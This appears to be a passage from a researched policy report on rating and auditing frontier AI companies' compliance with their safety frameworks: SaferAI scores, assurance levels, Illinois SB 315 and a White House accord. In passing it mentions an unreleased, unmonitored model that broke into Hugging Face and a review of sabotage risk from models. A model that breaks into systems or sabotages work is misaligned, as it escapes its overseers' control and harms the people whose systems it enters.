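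An outside reviewer may also depend on the company it reviews. The institute now surveys companies about their financial and governance ties to each evaluator, and about whether the evaluator relies on them commercially. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI are expanding their work with evaluators amid doubts about the field's independence and the state of its science.

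Even in this area, most of the evidence comes from the companies, which write the system cards, answer the survey and decide what to leave out. The institute acknowledges that it can't verify individual claims and must assume that official reports are truthful, which it calls a significant limitation given the stakes. It also can't easily distinguish a company that does little from one that does a lot and publishes little. A grade for conduct therefore often reflects the company's own description of its conduct. Investigative reporting and whistleblowers sometimes correct that description, but only where someone has disclosed information.

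### Broken promises and vague ones

SaferAI says that because it takes companies' policies at face value, its ratings may be too high for companies that promise a lot and follow through poorly, and too low for those with strong practices that they don't write down. It adds that outsiders can't tell these two kinds of company apart without independent auditing.

xAI shows how much a few sentences can earn. The Future of Life Institute's *Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025), a score sheet from July 2025 whose criteria match SaferAI's, includes marks for setting a risk tolerance, meaning the most harm a company is prepared to risk. xAI got 90% for describing its tolerance in words, 75% for putting it at least partly into numbers and 50% for doing so fully. These average 71%. They make up four-fifths of the mark, and xAI got nothing for the remaining fifth, on how it chose its tolerance, which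 brings the result to 57%. Meta came second with 24%, and Anthropic got 7%. This one topic supplied 20 of the 31 points that xAI received for risk analysis.

The following month xAI published its limit on dishonesty and then released a model far above it. In its December paper, which used slightly revised criteria, SaferAI lowered xAI's mark for risk tolerance to 13%, but because of the policy's wording rather than the release. SaferAI noted that xAI had named a level of harm from misuse (more than a hundred deaths or a billion dollars in damage) but had set no tolerance for losing control of a model.

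Ratings based on a policy's text can penalize a company more for openly dropping a commitment than for quietly breaking it. In the December paper, Anthropic shared the top mark, 50%, for its commitment to halt development if its safeguards fell short. Once Anthropic deleted its promise to pause, a rater reading the new version had good reason to lower that mark. If Anthropic had kept the promise in its policy but ignored it, the mark would have stayed the same. The index has less of this problem because its reviewers see more than the policy, but none of its 37 indicators is specifically about whether a company followed its own policy. The closest one concerns the Seoul commitments.

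Vague commitments lower a company's rating but are harder to break. Suppose that Larkspur replaced "meaningful" with "at least ten percentage points". Its rating would deservedly rise, because anyone who saw the trial's results would know that Heron had crossed the threshold. But it would also be much easier to catch Larkspur breaking its rule. If Larkspur wrote instead that it "may run a trial where appropriate", its rating would fall, but running the trial two weeks late would no longer break a promise. Anyone who judged companies only by how many promises they broke would therefore trust the vaguest company most.

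SaferAI replies that precise commitments are supposed to expose a company to criticism and even legal liability, because that exposure is how a policy holds the company accountable. SaferAI is right about what a policy is for, but companies still have a legal reason to promise little. Stein-Perlman raised the same problem in an online discussion about a possible "wall of shame" for AI companies, which he worried would discourage specific promises. He argued that a company that makes real commitments and breaks some tends to be better than one that never makes any. Someone suggested a table with separate colours for companies that had promised nothing, those that had promised to act and those that had acted. Stein-Perlman called this progress, but he thought nearly all existing commitments were too weak or vague for compliance to reveal much about safety.

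The ratings are most reliable when they report that something is missing. For example, SaferAI finds that no company has promised not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings, and anyone can confirm this by reading twelve public documents. A high rating needs more evidence, because the promise behind it may be badly designed or go unkept. SaferAI gives the example of a company that scores well for committing to a third-party audit, then hires an auditor with too little expertise or independence to find problems.

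## Independent audits: designs, laws and objections

A compliance audit could establish facts that ratings don't, such as when Google ran its extra tests on Deep Think, or how OpenAI's staff interpreted their own rule before they had a model to release. Illinois became the first American state to require such audits when it passed a law in 2026, but they don't begin until 2028. Six companies have promised the White House that they will hire external auditors by the end of December.

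### What an auditor would examine

The most practical guide is *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025), from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation. It covers the choices that a company and its auditor would have to make. It uses the term "reviews" because the checks it envisages are voluntary.

In the Larkspur example, an auditor might start with organisation charts and board minutes, which show who was supposed to approve Heron's release. Approval emails and internal reports would show whether and when those people approved it. Interviews with staff might reveal that an executive signed the report on the novice trial without reading it. Test results and system logs would show which version of Heron the novices used. Each step gives the auditor better evidence and more sensitive information. An auditor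 who stopped at the charts and minutes would probably never find out that the trial was two weeks late.

The auditor also has to turn the policy into something checkable. The simplest way is to grade each promise as the company wrote it, but then a vague promise gets a debatable grade. Auditors in finance and technology more often use a list of controls, specific measures that either exist or don't. Homewood and colleagues give the example of a company that wants its safety case, a structured argument that a model is safe, to stay accurate after release. Its controls might include two named employees who monitor the safety case and a quarterly review of threats. The company, or a firm it hires, writes this list, so the company still interprets its own rules, but it does so in advance. If OpenAI had written down in 2025 which safeguards a High cyber rating required, it would probably have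 found the ambiguity before GPT-5.3-Codex was ready.

No type of firm has all the skills needed for compliance reviews of frontier AI developers. The Big Four accounting firms (KPMG, EY, PwC and Deloitte) have long experience checking compliance and protecting confidential information, but they know little about frontier AI. Evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research know the models but, as of 2025, had never done a compliance review. Homewood and colleagues suggest pairing the two.

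What the public would learn from an audit depends heavily on its design. In the most thorough version, the auditor sees every kind of evidence once a year, and the company publishes a summary and delays certain actions until it complies in key areas. In the minimal version, the auditor reads high-level documents, and the company announces that a review took place but doesn't have to delay anything. After either version, the company could truthfully say that an outsider had reviewed its compliance.

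### Four levels of assurance

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose labels that would show this difference. The audits they propose are broader than compliance audits because they also judge a company against regulations and industry practice. They define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) and give cost estimates that they call very uncertain.

| Level | Duration | Access | What the audit can establish | Estimated cost |
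|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Versions of one system, without its inner workings; some internal documents | No glaring problems, if the company's statements are true | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Partial view of the inner workings of key systems; samples of logs; decision records; staff interviews | Negligence, selective reporting, and gaps between policy and practice in the areas sampled | $1 million or more |
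| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models, processes and decisions, with continuous monitoring | Most concealment and corner-cutting | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, surprise inspections and several separate audit teams | Deliberate deception, even by a company with large resources | Several million dollars a year |

For checking compliance, the step from AAL-1 to AAL-2 matters most. An AAL-1 auditor largely accepts what the company says, which leaves much of the self-assessment in place. An AAL-2 auditor relies mainly on direct evidence, and one of the paper's sample conclusions at this level is that the auditor "confirmed the release gate was followed for this deployment". Outsiders had no such confirmation in any of the three disputed releases. An AAL-2 auditor could still miss a problem outside the sample or deliberate concealment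 by the company.

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They expected AAL-2 to be practical by mid-2026, but considered AAL-3 very difficult and AAL-4 not yet feasible. They describe AAL-4 as "treaty-grade", for uses such as verifying a safety agreement between the United States and China.

They also warn that an accurate audit of one system can give a false picture of the company as a whole. A developer has many models besides its flagship, including internal ones with wider permissions. The model that broke into Hugging Face was unreleased and unmonitored, so even a flawless audit of OpenAI's public products could have missed it.

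### Reviews that companies have arranged

According to Brundage and colleagues, auditing as they define it did not yet exist at the end of 2025. METR's review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models came closest, and they count it among the first AAL-1 audits. Outsiders had also reviewed OpenAI's safety work on its open-weight model gpt-oss, and OpenAI and Anthropic had assessed each other's systems. Like METR's later risk report, these reviews didn't cover compliance.

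None of them is the roughly annual compliance review that Anthropic promised in version 2.2 of its policy. Anthropic may still have carried out the review, since it hadn't promised to publish the findings. It also doesn't seem to have given up on audits with version 3.0, since the Future of Life Institute still credited it with commitments to third-party audits in the summer of 2026. But unpublished findings can reassure only the people allowed to read them.

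### What the laws require

California's SB 53 leaves large developers to check for themselves whether they follow their published frameworks. A developer must describe how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks and, when it releases a model, disclose how far outside evaluators were involved. Latham & Watkins' client alert *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) calls the first requirement a "self-described policy commitment" and contrasts it with a duty to undergo an audit. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, has similar terms. Advocates had wanted more from both states, but neither final law kept an audit requirement, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*.

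Brundage and colleagues find that the European Union's Code of Practice, which helps companies comply with the EU's AI Act, fully addresses misuse and unintended behaviour by AI systems, while the California and New York laws address them only in part. But Homewood and colleagues report that the Code's third draft recommended that companies themselves assess whether they will adhere to their own frameworks. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) groups parts of the AI Act with the California and New York laws as rules under which developers assess and disclose their own risks.

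Illinois went further with SB 315, which the governor signed in July. The bill passed the Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). It applies to companies that train the largest models and had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. From 1 January 2028, each of them must hire a third party every year to audit its compliance with the part of the law on safety frameworks. Since that part requires a company to "comply with" the framework it publishes, the auditor has to check whether the company followed its own rules.

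The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* gives the auditor access to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the work, including unredacted versions of what the company has published. The company may require the auditor to work on its premises and may restrict copying and even note-taking. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other. The company may pay the auditor, but the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor must have experience employing or contracting with people who understand the safety of frontier models.

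In the report, the auditor must state whether the company has "substantially complied", describe and explain any material deviations, and assess the company's internal controls. The auditor must also disclose its methods, the kind of information it reviewed and any conflicts of interest. Within 30 days, the company publishes a summary and a redacted copy. The company makes the redactions itself, to protect trade secrets, security or public safety, and must describe and justify them as far as it safely can. State officials can ask to see the report, but the company may redact that copy too.

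In Larkspur's case, the auditor would have to report the late trial and the company's explanation for it if the delay counted as a material deviation. The law wouldn't make Larkspur withdraw Heron. The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) points out that failing to have the audit done is itself a violation. A $3 million fine would be at most 0.6% of a year's revenue for any company the law covers, so a published finding of non-compliance may worry companies more.

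### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed a voluntary agreement, the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. The companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI. They agreed to set up "robust internal controls", to work with an "independent external auditor" who assesses whether the controls work, and to have a board committee at each company consider the auditors' reports (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Trump called the accord "morally binding". The White House announced no means of enforcing it (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*).

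The accord at first had no deadlines. On 3 December the White House published some, which Stan (2026) sets out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By 31 December, each company is to hire its auditor, form an internal team to monitor model safety and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will aim to hold a board committee meeting on compliance. There is no deadline for completing an audit.

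The companies will therefore hire auditors up to a month before they have to settle the standards that the auditors will check. This could help if an auditor spots an untestable standard before it is final. But an auditor that helps design controls and then reports on whether they work is partly assessing its own work. The accord's audit may also be narrower than Illinois's, because a company's controls could work as designed even if the company broke a promise in its published policy.

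The accord probably won't replace the Illinois audit. Illinois lets a company comply through a federal law, regulation or guidance document instead, but only one that requires independent audits under substantially equivalent or stricter terms. According to the accord, it may make sense to turn its steps into law "over time", and an audit rule written then could meet the Illinois condition.

### Objections to audits

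Under both the Illinois law and the accord, the company hires its own auditor, so an auditor who wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient. Homewood and colleagues expect the pressure to be greatest on small auditors, which might get much of their income from one AI company. Brundage and colleagues cite Enron and Wirecard as examples of what can happen when auditors depend on a few large clients. Illinois bans fees that depend on the audit's result, but an auditor may still hope for a contract the next year. The state's audit rules also don't expressly stop an auditor from selling the same company consulting or model evaluations, although a court might decide that such sales create a financial interest.

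Brundage and colleagues want stronger protections, including waiting periods for people who move between AI companies and auditors, and a body that audits the auditors, as the United States has for accounting firms. From AAL-3 upwards, they also want someone other than the audited company to pay the auditor. Some auditors are asking for rules as well. The head of the audit firm Schellman sees a "giant loophole" in the accord and asks who will audit the auditors (Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*). In a Federal News Network commentary, *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), another auditor argues that a credible market would protect careful auditors from being undercut by careless ones. Both auditors have a commercial interest, since strict rules favour established firms, but they are right that a company free to choose any auditor can choose an undemanding one.

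Auditors who are both independent and expert are also hard to find. Many of the people who understand frontier models best already work with the companies, as METR and Apollo Research do with OpenAI. Latham & Watkins expects few candidates to qualify under the Illinois requirements in the short term, because financial auditors may not know AI safety and safety researchers may lack audit experience or institutional independence. Those requirements start in 2028, so the field has about a year and a half to train people, but the accord gave companies four weeks, and some will probably hire whoever is available.

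Companies also worry about leaks, with some reason. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that found 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. In one case they describe, an insider at Amazon's cloud business noticed a weakness during a compliance review and later used it to access data belonging to the bank Capital One. Banks, cloud providers and defence contractors still admit auditors, but manage the risk by vetting them, recording which files they open and keeping sensitive documents in a supervised room. Auditors can answer most compliance questions without the model's weights. For example, they can check the date of Larkspur's trial from emails and logs. But the protections can go too far. An auditor who may not take notes will find it harder to defend a finding that the company disputes.

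Employees may also hold back because they fear retaliation or worry that a written finding will later help someone prove negligence in court. But Homewood and colleagues cite evidence that employees sometimes tell reviewers about problems they have kept from senior management. Private interviews make that more likely, as does whistleblower protection, which the Illinois law includes.

A harder problem is that a weak policy is easy to follow. Larkspur could pass an audit because its staff had discussed the 11 points and decided they weren't "meaningful". Companies that expect an audit may also promise less, and Anthropic already kept its most detailed promises out of the document it wrote for California. Illinois requires a framework to cover ten subjects, including capability thresholds and internal use of models, but doesn't set the thresholds. A pass could then mislead people who take it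 to mean that the model is safe.

When a company's promises are too vague to check, auditors can limit the damage by identifying them in their reports. The company would then have to clarify them or face the same criticism the next year. A separate review of whether the policy is adequate would help more, but it needs a standard from outside the company, and experts don't yet agree on one.

That disagreement is also the best argument for letting companies write the rules. Nobody in 2023 could have drafted a good statute for the models of 2026. Even OpenAI found by August that its 2025 framework needed rewriting. A legislature would have been slower, and a detailed law might have kept requiring tests that no longer measured anything useful. Trump made a cruder version of this argument in September, saying the models were too complex for outsiders to get into easily.

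But this argument is about who should write the rules, not who should check that companies follow them. One can accept it and still want audits, an approach often called "trust but verify". Brundage and colleagues favour private auditors under public oversight, partly because governments struggle to hire enough experts and keep up with the technology. Dean Ball of the Foundation for American Innovation is a co-author, though the paper notes that not every co-author endorses every claim. Illinois has adopted much of this approach. The company decides what its framework requires, the law obliges it to comply, and a private auditor checks whether it does.

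Fast change also makes auditing harder. When a company revises its policy as often as Anthropic did in early 2026, an annual auditor first has to establish which version applied to each release. The findings might arrive months after the company had replaced the model. Brundage and colleagues would therefore add reviews after major releases and incidents, and would let findings expire when the facts behind them change. Illinois requires only the annual audit, which can identify past violations but can't prevent current ones.
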